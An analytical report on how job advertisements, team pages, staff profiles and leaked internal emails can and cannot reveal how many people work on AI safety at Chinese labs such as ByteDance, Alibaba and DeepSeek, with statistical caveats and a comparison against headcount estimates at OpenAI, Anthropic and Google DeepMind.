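# Job postings and team structures as evidence of safety staffing at Chinese AI labs

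## What counts as a safety role, and where outsiders look for one

Safety staffing at an AI company is the number of people who work mainly on making its models safe, and their share of the technical staff. Outsiders cannot look up these figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, five leading Chinese developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Researchers and journalists have to infer them from job advertisements, team pages, staff profiles and news of reorganisations.

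Outsiders look for evidence of safety staffing because Chinese labs publish little about severe risks from AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack or escapes its operators' control. Perhaps few people at these companies work on such risks, or perhaps people do so in places where outsiders do not look.

Part of the evidence that few people do safety work is that companies have not met their safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments that closely resembled those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers after the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled its commitments, though it called compliance elsewhere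 patchy too. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with people in the industry at the following year's conference. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded from them that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several of the people he spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave less computing power for testing.

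Outsiders may miss safety work at Chinese companies because of how the companies organise it. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* summarises press reports that most Chinese model teams have until now handled safety and alignment within the company's overall safety and compliance system. Compliance staff answer to managers and regulators and have little reason to write papers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, by the research institute Epoch AI, cautions that a company with no public ad in a product area may already have an internal team working on it. By extension, the same may be true of safety. Paul Triolo, in his part of the dispatch by Graylin and colleagues, argues that foreigners looking for China's AI safety institute may have asked the wrong question, because China spreads the work across a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies. His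 argument concerns national institutions, so it supports the point about companies only by analogy.

Job ads can help show which explanation is right. If few people work on severe risks, ads for such work should be rare in every department, but if compliance teams do the work, the ads should exist under other departments and names.

### The five companies

ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, builds its Doubao models in a research unit called Seed, set up in 2023. In October 2026, Seed announced a separate alignment and preparedness department. Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops its Qwen models in a team of the same name.

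DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, became famous abroad in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *DeepSeek大规模招聘* (2026), it was founded in July 2023 and at first relied on the profits of its parent, the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, until it raised about 51 billion yuan in its first funding round in 2026. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. According to Epoch AI, 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on its customers' own infrastructure. Moonshot, a private start-up, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu and Moonshot are both far smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba.

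Even the total head counts are rough estimates. An estimate in *字節跳動徵才 強攻機器人*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group (UDN), gives Seed perhaps more than 300 regular employees in 2025. Outside estimates in UDN's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力* put 2,000 people on ByteDance's Doubao and fewer than 200 at DeepSeek in the same year. By September 2026, outside guesses for DeepSeek were 300 to 500, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *DeepSeek大扩招*. The share of safety staff depends heavily on which total is used, since ten safety researchers would be about 3% of a 300-person Seed and 0.5% of a 2,000-person Doubao operation.

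### Four kinds of work under one word

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and translators do not always choose the same one. In ByteDance's *Large Model Application Algorithm Research Scientist*, an English-language ad for a job in Singapore, the same team appears as "Content Security" and, a few words later, as "Content Safety". Triolo notes in the report by Graylin and colleagues that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability in China than to loss of control or weapons, though he saw this beginning to change at the 2026 conference. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that the working definition of "safety" was security and information control.

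An ad for an "AI *anquan*" role can refer to any of several jobs. Four kinds of work appear under that label or next to it.

Content safety (内容安全) keeps a model's output within the law and the censorship rules, usually by filtering and review. Lenovo, the computer maker, advertised a job monitoring and reviewing the risk-control logs of large-model products and making sure that all content meets the company's "内容安全政策、法律法规以及社会伦理标准" (content-safety policy, laws and regulations, and standards of social ethics). But content-safety teams can also employ people who do other work. ByteDance's Singapore team builds systems to spot risks on the company's international products, but the research project in its ad is about training models to reason better through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. A count of content-safety staff would include the person who takes that job, who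 might spend most of the week on general model research.

Information security (信息安全) protects a company's systems from intruders. *Information Security (SC)*, a Chinese-language ad from the video-call company Zoom, is for an "AI 安全工程师", which translates equally well as "AI safety engineer" or "AI security engineer". The duties show that this is a security job, since the engineer carries out security assessments and strengthens Zoom's security infrastructure. Some security research is even further from safety. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists an "AI Security Researcher" job at MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, under "AI safety & policy". According to the board's AI-generated description, the researcher strengthens the model's own cybersecurity capabilities, including finding vulnerabilities and testing ways to break into systems. That may help defenders, but making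 the model more capable is different from making it safer.

Alignment (对齐, *duiqi*) means making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend, but in job ads it often means ordinary training. Baidu, the search company, advertised a model-engineering job in English through Harvard's career service, listing "RLHF, alignment optimization" between fine-tuning and faster inference. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that score well. Developers use RLHF both to make chatbots polite and useful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, so readers can't tell the employer's purpose from the term alone. A single ad can also combine different kinds of safety work. The recruitment agency Randstad looked for an engineer in "AI安全" whose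 duties included both vulnerability scanning (漏洞扫描) and techniques for post-training (后训练技术), the stage at which alignment happens.

Frontier safety deals with severe risks from the most capable models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines "frontier" risks as high-severity risks associated with general-purpose AI models, and includes a section on models that copy themselves. *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範*, from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, clearly describes this kind of work at ByteDance's new safety and alignment department: "防範CBRN（化學、生物、放射、核）等前沿能力風險", or guarding against frontier-capability risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Ordinary job ads are seldom so clear. In a ByteDance Seed ad, reproduced in *Model Safety Analyst* on the jobs site Outscal,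 the analyst designs tests of "safety-related behaviors, failure modes", which could cover weapons knowledge or rude replies.

A broad count of safety staff would include people working on content safety, frontier safety, and the part of alignment aimed at preventing harm. It would exclude information security, which protects the company's systems but does not make the model's behaviour safe. However, the disagreement about Chinese labs is about frontier safety, and a lab can raise its broad count by hiring hundreds of content reviewers without adding any frontier safety staff.

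### Who writes the public signals, and why

Hiring teams and their recruiters write the ads on company careers sites to attract suitable applicants, so they have a reason to be accurate about skills. Epoch AI therefore treats the ads as a third source on Chinese labs, alongside technical papers and news. The teams and recruiters have less reason to be accurate about numbers. One posting may lead to no hire, one hire or several, and other sites copy postings and keep them. The Singapore ad, job code A130868A, also appears on the job board of the investment firm TCV, dated May 27, 2025, under ByteDance's *Large Model Application Algorithm Research Scientist* (2025). Anyone who adds up results from several sites without matching the codes will count that job twice.

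BOSS Zhipin (BOSS直聘) is a Chinese recruitment platform where employers post jobs and category tags help applicants find them. Lenovo's listing there for a *Senior AI Cyber Security Engineer* has a tag for information-security certificates, but the first duty it lists concerns the cybersecurity side of Lenovo's "responsible AI objectives". An outsider might therefore count it as a security role or a safety role, depending on whether they filtered by tag or searched for "responsible AI". Text copied from the page also has the platform's name inserted in the middle of ordinary words, probably to hinder scraping, which can make keyword searches miss matches. Recruitment agencies post jobs too, and when they don't name the client, as in the Randstad ad, outsiders can't tell which company is hiring.

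LinkedIn is more useful for offices abroad than for those in China, because it closed its last app for the mainland in 2023. Companies use it to post English-language roles. Employees write their own profiles, mainly for future employers, so they have some reason to stress safety work if they hope to move into AI safety, and to leave out work on censorship.

Companies publish recruitment posts through official accounts on WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese internet users have. DeepSeek used its account on June 25, 2026 to announce that it wanted to at least double every department. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that ByteDance's Seed used its account to look for an initial ten researchers for its new alignment team. Such posts are partly advertising for the company, and competitors, investors and officials read them as well as applicants. Team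 heads also recruit in their own names. *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位* (Liu Xiaojie, 刘晓洁, 2026) reports that Cui Tianyi, who leads a DeepSeek team that builds software for AI agents, wrote that he interviewed people every day and put small ads on all sorts of platforms. Those ads may never reach the careers site.

Campus programmes recruit students by graduating class. ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* is open to students who graduate between September 2026 and August 2027, with internships for those who finish later. Alibaba runs a similar scheme called Alibaba Star. Companies use these programmes to compete for talented students and often care more about the person than the post, so a campus ad may describe a research topic without specifying a team. Someone hired this way may end up doing safety work that no ad mentioned, or may answer an ad about safety and end up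 doing other work.

Labs write their own team pages, and they want to attract applicants and look serious to other researchers. ByteDance Seed's website has listed eight teams, including one named Responsible AI. The listing shows that the lab wanted a team with this name on its site, and probably that some people worked in it, but not what they did. The first of the selected papers on the team's page (ByteDance Seed, *Responsible AI*) presents an agent with long-term memory, which seems like capability research, not safety research. Team pages rarely give a head count, and outsiders don't know how quickly labs update them after a reorganisation.

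Third parties who sell or share research on the industry also publish staff profiles. Tech Buzz China (2026) reports that Yu Bowen, who led post-training for Qwen, left Alibaba on March 4, 2026 and took a post-training job at Seed on March 12. Such profiles are good evidence of who moved where. But post-training includes alignment in the everyday sense, so an observer could count Yu as an alignment leader at either company without knowing how much of his time went to safety.

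Press reports of internal emails are the most detailed of the sources and the hardest to check. A manager writes the email to tell staff about a new structure, and usually to justify it. Someone then passes it to a journalist, with or without the company's approval, and the journalist chooses what to repeat. ByteDance's department was reported this way. etnet credits the Shanghai outlet The Paper, and Lianhe Zaobao credits two other mainland outlets, but all of them describe one email, so the number of articles adds little confidence. Reorganisations that do not mention safety can also matter. TechNode, relaying a Chinese report, wrote that Seed had earlier created four departments, two of them for post-training its models for work and for chat. If alignment at Seed mostly meant training on human feedback, most of it would have been in those two departments, under titles that a search for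 *anquan* would not find.

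## What 1,604 Chinese job postings can and cannot show

Epoch AI found 1,604 open jobs at six Chinese AI developers, ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. It took this snapshot on June 23, 2026. Cheryl Wu, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho scraped the ads, and either Wu or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 translated them. Their article came out the next day in Epoch AI's newsletter for informal and opinionated pieces.

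The authors wanted to know what the companies were building and what was holding them back, and some ads contained direct evidence. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main software for running language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. The authors took this as proof that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia chips. In another ad, ByteDance Seed gave priority to people who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese lines of chips. Zhipu told applicants that it had trained GLM-Image, its image generator, entirely on domestic chips. The authors guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely use them for pre-training, the first large stage of training, on their biggest models. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the biggest models. The authors couldn't tell from the ads how close the labs are to doing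 without Nvidia, because that depends on how much computing power each lab has and how the lab uses it.

Safety ads have the same limit. An ad for someone to test a model's knowledge of pathogens would show that a lab wanted such a person, but not how many it already employed.

The authors also used the ads to compare business strategies. Most of Zhipu's sales and marketing ads were for jobs selling to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot mostly advertised for marketers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were all hiring people to build or run their own data centres. ByteDance and Alibaba had jobs in robotics and wearable devices, while the jobs at DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly related to language models.

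Beijing appeared in 63% of the postings. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, so reading only ads from offices abroad, like ByteDance's in Singapore, shows an outsider a small part of the hiring.

The sharpest contrast with American labs was in required experience. The Chinese labs asked for 1.6 years on average, while OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind asked for 5.5. But the Chinese figure depends heavily on how the authors treated ads that state no requirement, and two of the article's notes give different rules. According to one, they counted such ads as zero years. According to the other, they counted them as zero only if they were campus ads and otherwise left them out. When they used only ads with an explicit number, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American average stayed at 5.5. The gap is real, but nearly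 half of it comes from how they treated ads with no stated requirement.

Chinese labs recruit heavily from universities, as the government encourages them to, and campus ads made up nearly 20% of the open engineering roles. These ads often don't specify a team, so a reader looking for safety jobs may be unable to classify many of them.

### The missing row

The article ends with a table of eight areas: coding, role-play and companion chatbots, robotics, AI for science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and hardware. For each area, the table marks each company "yes", with links to one or two ads, or "none". The rows cover only products and fields of application, so the lack of a row for safety or alignment doesn't show that the 1,604 ads contained no safety jobs. The article's only mention of AI safety is a remark about Anthropic.

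A safety row in this format would not have answered the staffing question, since a company with one safety ad and a company with forty would both get a "yes". A "none" would be even weaker evidence, as the authors warn that a company without ads may still have a team. This warning probably matters more for safety than for robots, because safety staff may work in compliance departments, where an outsider searching for research jobs would not think to look.

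The pooled percentages are also weak evidence about any single company. DeepSeek had 47 of the 1,604 postings, about 3%, so the totals would be similar whether all of its postings were for safety jobs or none were.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of safety roles in these ads or in a similar set from Chinese labs. The closest thing is *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), an analysis published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. It covers jobs in agents, search, data centres, procurement, law and finance, and mentions no safety role. But it is about DeepSeek's commercial strategy and does not claim that safety roles were absent. An anonymous tracker, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), has a "Safety & Alignment" category but profiles no Chinese labs.

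### An open role is not an employee

If someone went through the 1,604 ads and found 30 safety roles, that would not show that the six companies have about 30 safety staff, or even that they are adding 30.

Job ads are evidence about hiring, but they don't show who a company already employs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study of American labs, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) noted that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or brand new.

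One posting can also stand for many hires or none. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) also reports ByteDance Seed's drive for ten safety researchers, which an outsider might count as one opening or ten, depending on how the company lays out its ads. The gap can be much wider. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* describes about 150 positions in just two tracks.

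Old ads and duplicates inflate the count. The best evidence comes from a much larger and older collection, analysed in *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's partner, the British machine-learning company AMPLYFI, downloaded 10.1 million ads from four Chinese job boards between February and July 2021. About a third of these, 3.3 million, were duplicates, meaning the same job was listed several times, edited by the employer, or shown in several parts of one site. The remaining 6.8 million were all still live, with posting dates from September 2016 to July 2021. A company's own careers site may have fewer of both because one employer controls the whole page, but a live ad doesn't prove that the employer is still hiring for the job.

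AMPLYFI removed duplicates only within each job board. A separate check found none across boards, which AMPLYFI says may be because the crawler collected only a fraction of each day's ads. Some ads do appear on more than one site. For example, ByteDance's Singapore ad was also on an investor's job board.

Some jobs are never advertised. Nearly 80% of the jobs in the CSET data required five years' experience or less, and Gehlhaus and colleagues suggest that companies fill more senior posts through referrals, recruitment firms and personal networks (*guanxi*). There is a little evidence for this at AI labs. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter issue, Colville quotes an AI researcher who told the Chinese outlet LatePost that referring someone's CV used to be enough to get them an interview, but that interviews are now much harder to get. The quotation is only suggestive, because a referred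 candidate may be applying for an advertised job. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a small personal project that collected 69 open roles at eight AI-safety organisations, likewise cautions that much senior hiring is never advertised. If so, ads would be especially poor evidence of the experienced people who lead safety teams.

Internal transfers may matter even more. A company can create a safety team in a day by moving people out of post-training or compliance, and it has no reason to advertise jobs its own employees are taking.

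### What zero safety ads out of 47 would mean

If an outsider read all 47 of DeepSeek's ads from June 23 and found no safety role, how much would they learn about the lab's safety staffing? The example is hypothetical, since Epoch AI did not report whether any of the ads were for safety roles.

If each ad independently has the same probability *p* of being for a safety role, the probability that none of *n* ads is for safety is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 3% of the lab's postings over the long run are safety roles, the probability that a snapshot of 47 contains none is 0.97^47, or about 24%. The table below repeats the calculation for other shares and numbers of ads. It includes a column for 17 because DeepSeek had that many postings in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026).

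| Long-run share of postings that are safety roles | Chance of none in 17 ads | Chance of none in 47 ads | Chance of none in 100 ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 84% | 62% | 37% |
| 3% | 60% | 24% | 5% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% | 0.6% |

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, finding no safety roles among 47 postings rules out only shares of safety roles above about 6%. Ten safety researchers in a lab of 300 are about 3% of staff. If such a lab hired for safety in proportion, 47 postings would include no safety roles about one time in four.

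The assumption of independence is generous, because companies tend to advertise related jobs together, for example when they start a new team or approve a budget. Suppose the 47 ads came in ten batches, each either all safety or all something else. There would then be only ten independent draws, and the chance of seeing no safety role at a 3% share would be 0.97^10, or about 74%. Finding none would exclude only shares above about 26%.

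A share of postings is also different from a share of staff. Suppose Lab A has ten people working on safety and no safety openings, while Lab B has no safety staff and three safety openings. Anyone comparing their careers pages would put B ahead, and a year later B might have hired three people, many more, or none.

Suppose each vacancy takes three months to fill and each ad stands for one hire. If A loses two safety people a year and replaces them, it has safety ads up for at most six months of the year, so a visitor on a random day has at least an even chance of finding none. If A instead decided to double its team of ten within a year, it would need about twelve hires (ten new people and two replacements) and would have about three ads open on a typical day. B's page also shows three ads, so three openings could mean either a team of ten that is doubling or no safety team at all.

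### How researchers sort ads, and where they go wrong

Even as a measure of hiring, a count of safety ads depends on how someone decides which ads are for safety. Nobody has published such a classification for Chinese labs, but the CSET study documents in detail how researchers sorted Chinese job ads into categories and what went wrong. The study predates today's chatbots and relied on general job boards, so its results are little help in assessing the six labs in Epoch AI's snapshot.

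Gehlhaus and colleagues defined the "AI workforce" as people who work on AI products or could do so with a little training. They divided it into two technical teams, a product team (such as product managers) and a commercial team (such as sales engineers). Six annotators at AMPLYFI labelled about 5,500 ads by hand, with a fifth label for jobs outside the AI workforce. AMPLYFI used most of these labels to train a version of BERT, an open-source language model, that was already pretrained on Chinese text. The model then sorted the remaining ads. CSET's staff labelled another 485 ads as a test.

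The authors report that annotators often disagreed, because the same skill could appear in several categories and some categories included one kind of engineer but left out another. They disagreed most about ads for product and commercial jobs, which the model also got wrong most often. Some of the labelling relied on English translations, which may have lost important context. AMPLYFI tuned the model for precision over recall, accepting that it would miss some technical jobs in order to avoid including non-technical ones. About 95% of the ads came from a single job board, 51Job, partly because other boards had stronger defences against scraping.

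A model used to identify safety ads would have the same problems, probably worse. "Alignment" can mean ordinary training, *anquan* can mean network security, and real safety ads are likely rare, so a few misclassified ads could double or halve the count.

The choice of definition mattered far more than the model's mistakes. Under the broad definition, the CSET data contained about 2.1 million AI jobs. Searching the technical ads for AI keywords such as "machine learning" found about 58,000, roughly 36 times fewer. Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* describes another definition, used by the labour-market company Lightcast, which counts any ad that mentions at least one skill from its list of AI skills and extends to AI ethics and governance. Lightcast updates the list every year, so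 part of a rise in AI jobs may come from skills added to the list.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's count of jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, groups AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering under "Safety/Security" but puts alignment under "Research". Using the "Safety/Security" total as the number of safety jobs would leave out alignment researchers and include security engineers.

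### How to make a careful count

Epoch AI's table labels two of its columns "ByteDance (Seed)" and "Alibaba (Qwen)", but a large group can have safety staff in other units. For example, ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Security-Flow)* (2026) is an ad for an "AI safety and security team" in Flow, an organisation separate from Seed. A careful count would therefore cover the parent company's careers site, campus recruitment site and overseas offices. For every ad, the researchers would save the full original text, the job code, the department and the date they first saw it, and use the codes to remove duplicates.

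Next come search terms in both languages. A first list might look like this:

| Kind of work | Chinese terms | English terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content safety | 内容安全, 审核, 风控 | content safety, moderation, trust and safety |
| Alignment | 对齐, 价值观, 后训练 | alignment, post-training, RLHF |
| Frontier safety | 前沿风险, 失控, 红队 | frontier risk, loss of control, red-teaming, preparedness, CBRN |
| Information security (to set aside) | 信息安全, 网络安全, 漏洞 | information security, cybersecurity, vulnerability |

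Someone would have to check the ads that the search terms matched, and also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many safety jobs the search had missed. Reading all 1,604 ads may be simpler. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 53 hours.

Readers would then classify each ad by its duties, because titles can overstate or understate a job's safety work. The ByteDance ad has "Security" in its title and "AI safety" in its text. DeepSeek's ad for a "Code Agent Data Engineer", analysed closely in The Strategist, includes a "Cybersecurity Special Project". A search for *anquan* would very likely catch the ad, but the engineer on that project must be able to write exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and trains agents to find vulnerabilities. This work mainly makes the model better at hacking, whatever DeepSeek plans to do with it, so a safety count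 should leave the job out unless its other duties point to testing or limiting that ability.

Many ads will mix kinds of work, so the researchers need a rule for counting them before they begin. When an ad listed several cities, Epoch AI split it equally between them on its map. Splitting an ad equally between duties would be cruder, since safety may be only one line at the bottom of a list of ten. A better rule might be to count an ad as a safety role only if most of its duties are safety work, and to report the mixed ads separately.

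Two people should classify every ad independently, preferably from the Chinese text. They should also report their agreement on the safety ads in particular, because overall agreement will be high even if they often disagree about which ads are for safety roles. Suppose each coder marks 40 of the 1,604 ads as safety roles and only 20 of these are the same. The coders agree on 97.5% of all the ads, since both marked most of them as something else, but they agree on only a third of the 60 ads that at least one of them marked as a safety role. A third reader could settle the disputes, and publishing the 40 disputed ads would let other people see how much the result depends on judgment.

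The last requirement is to repeat the snapshot. Epoch AI took its snapshot two days before DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, and before the main season for graduate hiring. Alibaba and ByteDance opened applications for 2027 graduates in August, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026), so a June count would miss whatever safety jobs those programmes included. Monthly snapshots over at least a year would cover both campus and ordinary hiring, and would show how long each ad stays up. An ad may vanish because the job was filled or cancelled, and finding out which requires other evidence, such as staff profiles.

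Repeating the collection also helps with small samples, as long as the researchers count each job only once. Again assuming independent postings, they would need about 100 distinct ads from a lab, none of them for safety, to rule out a safety share of 3%, and about 300 such ads to rule out 1%.

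## How the same signals perform at US labs

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (which Google owns but runs from London) are a useful test of job ads as evidence of safety staffing, because outsiders have other ways to estimate how many safety staff they employ. These labs don't publish the number either, but a business-intelligence firm has estimated it, and former employees often speak in public about the teams they left. Several people have also counted the labs' job ads.

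### Safety jobs in the ads

Denain and Hutcheson collected the four labs' job ads in early March 2026. Their main finding was that, in a year, the share of openings in sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. Denain and Hutcheson had no category for safety and didn't explain whether they counted safety researchers under research, so their study doesn't give the share of safety openings at any lab.

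Safety hiring can exceed the research share, because some safety jobs aren't research jobs. That same month, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*, Anthropic was looking for a policy specialist to design guardrails for prompts about chemical weapons and explosives. OpenAI was hiring researchers and a threat modeller for its Preparedness team, which works on catastrophic risks.

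A low share can also represent a fair number of jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings related to chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, so a 7% research share would be about 50 jobs. If OpenAI doubled its sales job postings and changed nothing else, the research share would drop to about 5.5%.

Two other counts do have safety categories, and they differ on OpenAI. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, probably written around the end of 2025, found the most safety openings at Anthropic, where the Safeguards team was hiring machine-learning engineers to build protections into its products. OpenAI had an alignment team but advertised no openings on it, and the author judged that its "safety" hiring was really ordinary security hiring. Only seven research jobs were open across OpenAI's ten named research teams. The author suggested that the teams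 might be full, or that OpenAI might be hiring privately or turning from research to products. The author leaned towards the last explanation because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers, but the ads are consistent with all three.

As of May 2026, the tracker *What frontier AI labs are actually building* listed 58 jobs at OpenAI in trust and safety, which usually means stopping people from misusing a product. It listed 48 trust and safety jobs and 18 safety and alignment jobs at Anthropic, and six safety and alignment jobs at Google DeepMind. The tracker attributes the hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic to the demands of government and corporate customers. That may be right, but it's a guess about motives, and the site explains little about how it sorted the ads.

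Some of the difference between the two counts is probably due to timing. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead a small team, 莊 reported in *OpenAI招聘「應變準備主管」年薪超過50萬美元* for a Taiwanese financial news site. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reports that in May 2026 the company wanted a Preparedness researcher to protect models from corrupted training data and track how far AI was automating the company's own research. By then, anyone still relying on the newsletter's count would have thought that OpenAI wasn't hiring for frontier safety.

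Some job ads that mention safety are for communications roles. In August 2026, Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* described OpenAI openings for people to explain its safety work to the public. OpenAI has since taken down one of them, for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", but a keyword search run while it was posted would have counted it as a safety job.

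### Estimates of the actual headcount

The best-known estimate comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (also published in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). When the labs declined to give her figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four labs, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

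Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health. It also looked beyond obvious job titles to anyone who might be doing such work, including "members of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Some of the bug bounty participants may not be employees. Glass.ai's count of 373 is therefore probably too high for frontier safety staff.

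Glass.ai's estimate may be too low as a count of everyone working on safety, because a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave her a better number. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on Olson's column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If these second-hand figures are right, about 50 of the total are at Google DeepMind.

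The closest thing to a figure from a lab in 2026 is Anthropic's statement in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), published in July, that it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and Axios gives no definition. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, puts its total staff at about 5,300 at the end of September, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Glass.ai's March figure of 119 would be 2.2% of that, which is probably an underestimate because the company has been hiring since. If "hundreds" means 300, the share is 5.7%.

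Anthropic has started to publish numbers about itself other than safety headcount. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Computing power may matter as much as people, but promises about it can be unreliable. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than humans, but it dissolved the team within a year.

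The most detailed account of a change in safety staffing comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 were left by August. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and had left before some of the others did, but he had worked there for two years and still had friends in safety. The article also names eight of the people who left, so others could check much of the story. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement to Fortune, but the article reports no headcount from the company.

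His figures cover only AGI safety. He noted that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its existing models, and that some former members of the superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. Two months later, however, Fortune (2024), which had published his account, wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. It also reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving the staff to other teams. An outsider who tracked only OpenAI's teams would have seen a safety team disappear, but would not have known whether its members still worked on safety.

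Kokotajlo counted people working on AGI safety, while Glass.ai counted almost anyone whose work might make AI safer. The gap between Kokotajlo's 16 and Mentat's 200 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years.

### How far openings and headcount agree

The table compares the staff estimates from Mint and Mentat with the openings in *What frontier AI labs are actually building*. The figure for Google DeepMind is the 373 minus the other labs' figures. The table omits xAI because the tracker has no number for its safety openings.

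| Lab | Estimated safety staff, March 2026 | Safety openings, May 2026 | Staff per opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 200 | 58 (trust and safety only) | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | 119 | 66 (48 trust and safety, 18 safety and alignment) | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | about 50 | 6 (safety and alignment only) | about 8 |

Google DeepMind is well behind the other two labs on both measures. The measures differ only narrowly on which lab comes first, since eight alignment openings at OpenAI would bring it level with Anthropic. The last column shows a bigger problem. An outsider who applied Anthropic's ratio of 1.8 people per ad to Google DeepMind's six ads would estimate 11 staff, less than a quarter of the other estimate.

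Some of that gap may come from how Google divides up work. Denain and Hutcheson found that DeepMind's ads reveal little about sales because Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini, its family of models. Google may also have people outside DeepMind who deal with misuse of Gemini, in which case DeepMind's ads would leave out much of the trust-and-safety hiring.

The ratio isn't stable at a single lab either. In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. If Anthropic had 119 safety staff, filling those jobs would have increased that number by 27%. Either the lab was expanding quickly or 119 was too low, and the ads are consistent with both explanations.

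Ads did better at showing the direction of change. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on the world's most serious problems. In early 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported that safety-relevant postings had fallen at OpenAI over the previous year and risen at Google DeepMind. The fall at OpenAI fits Kokotajlo's account.

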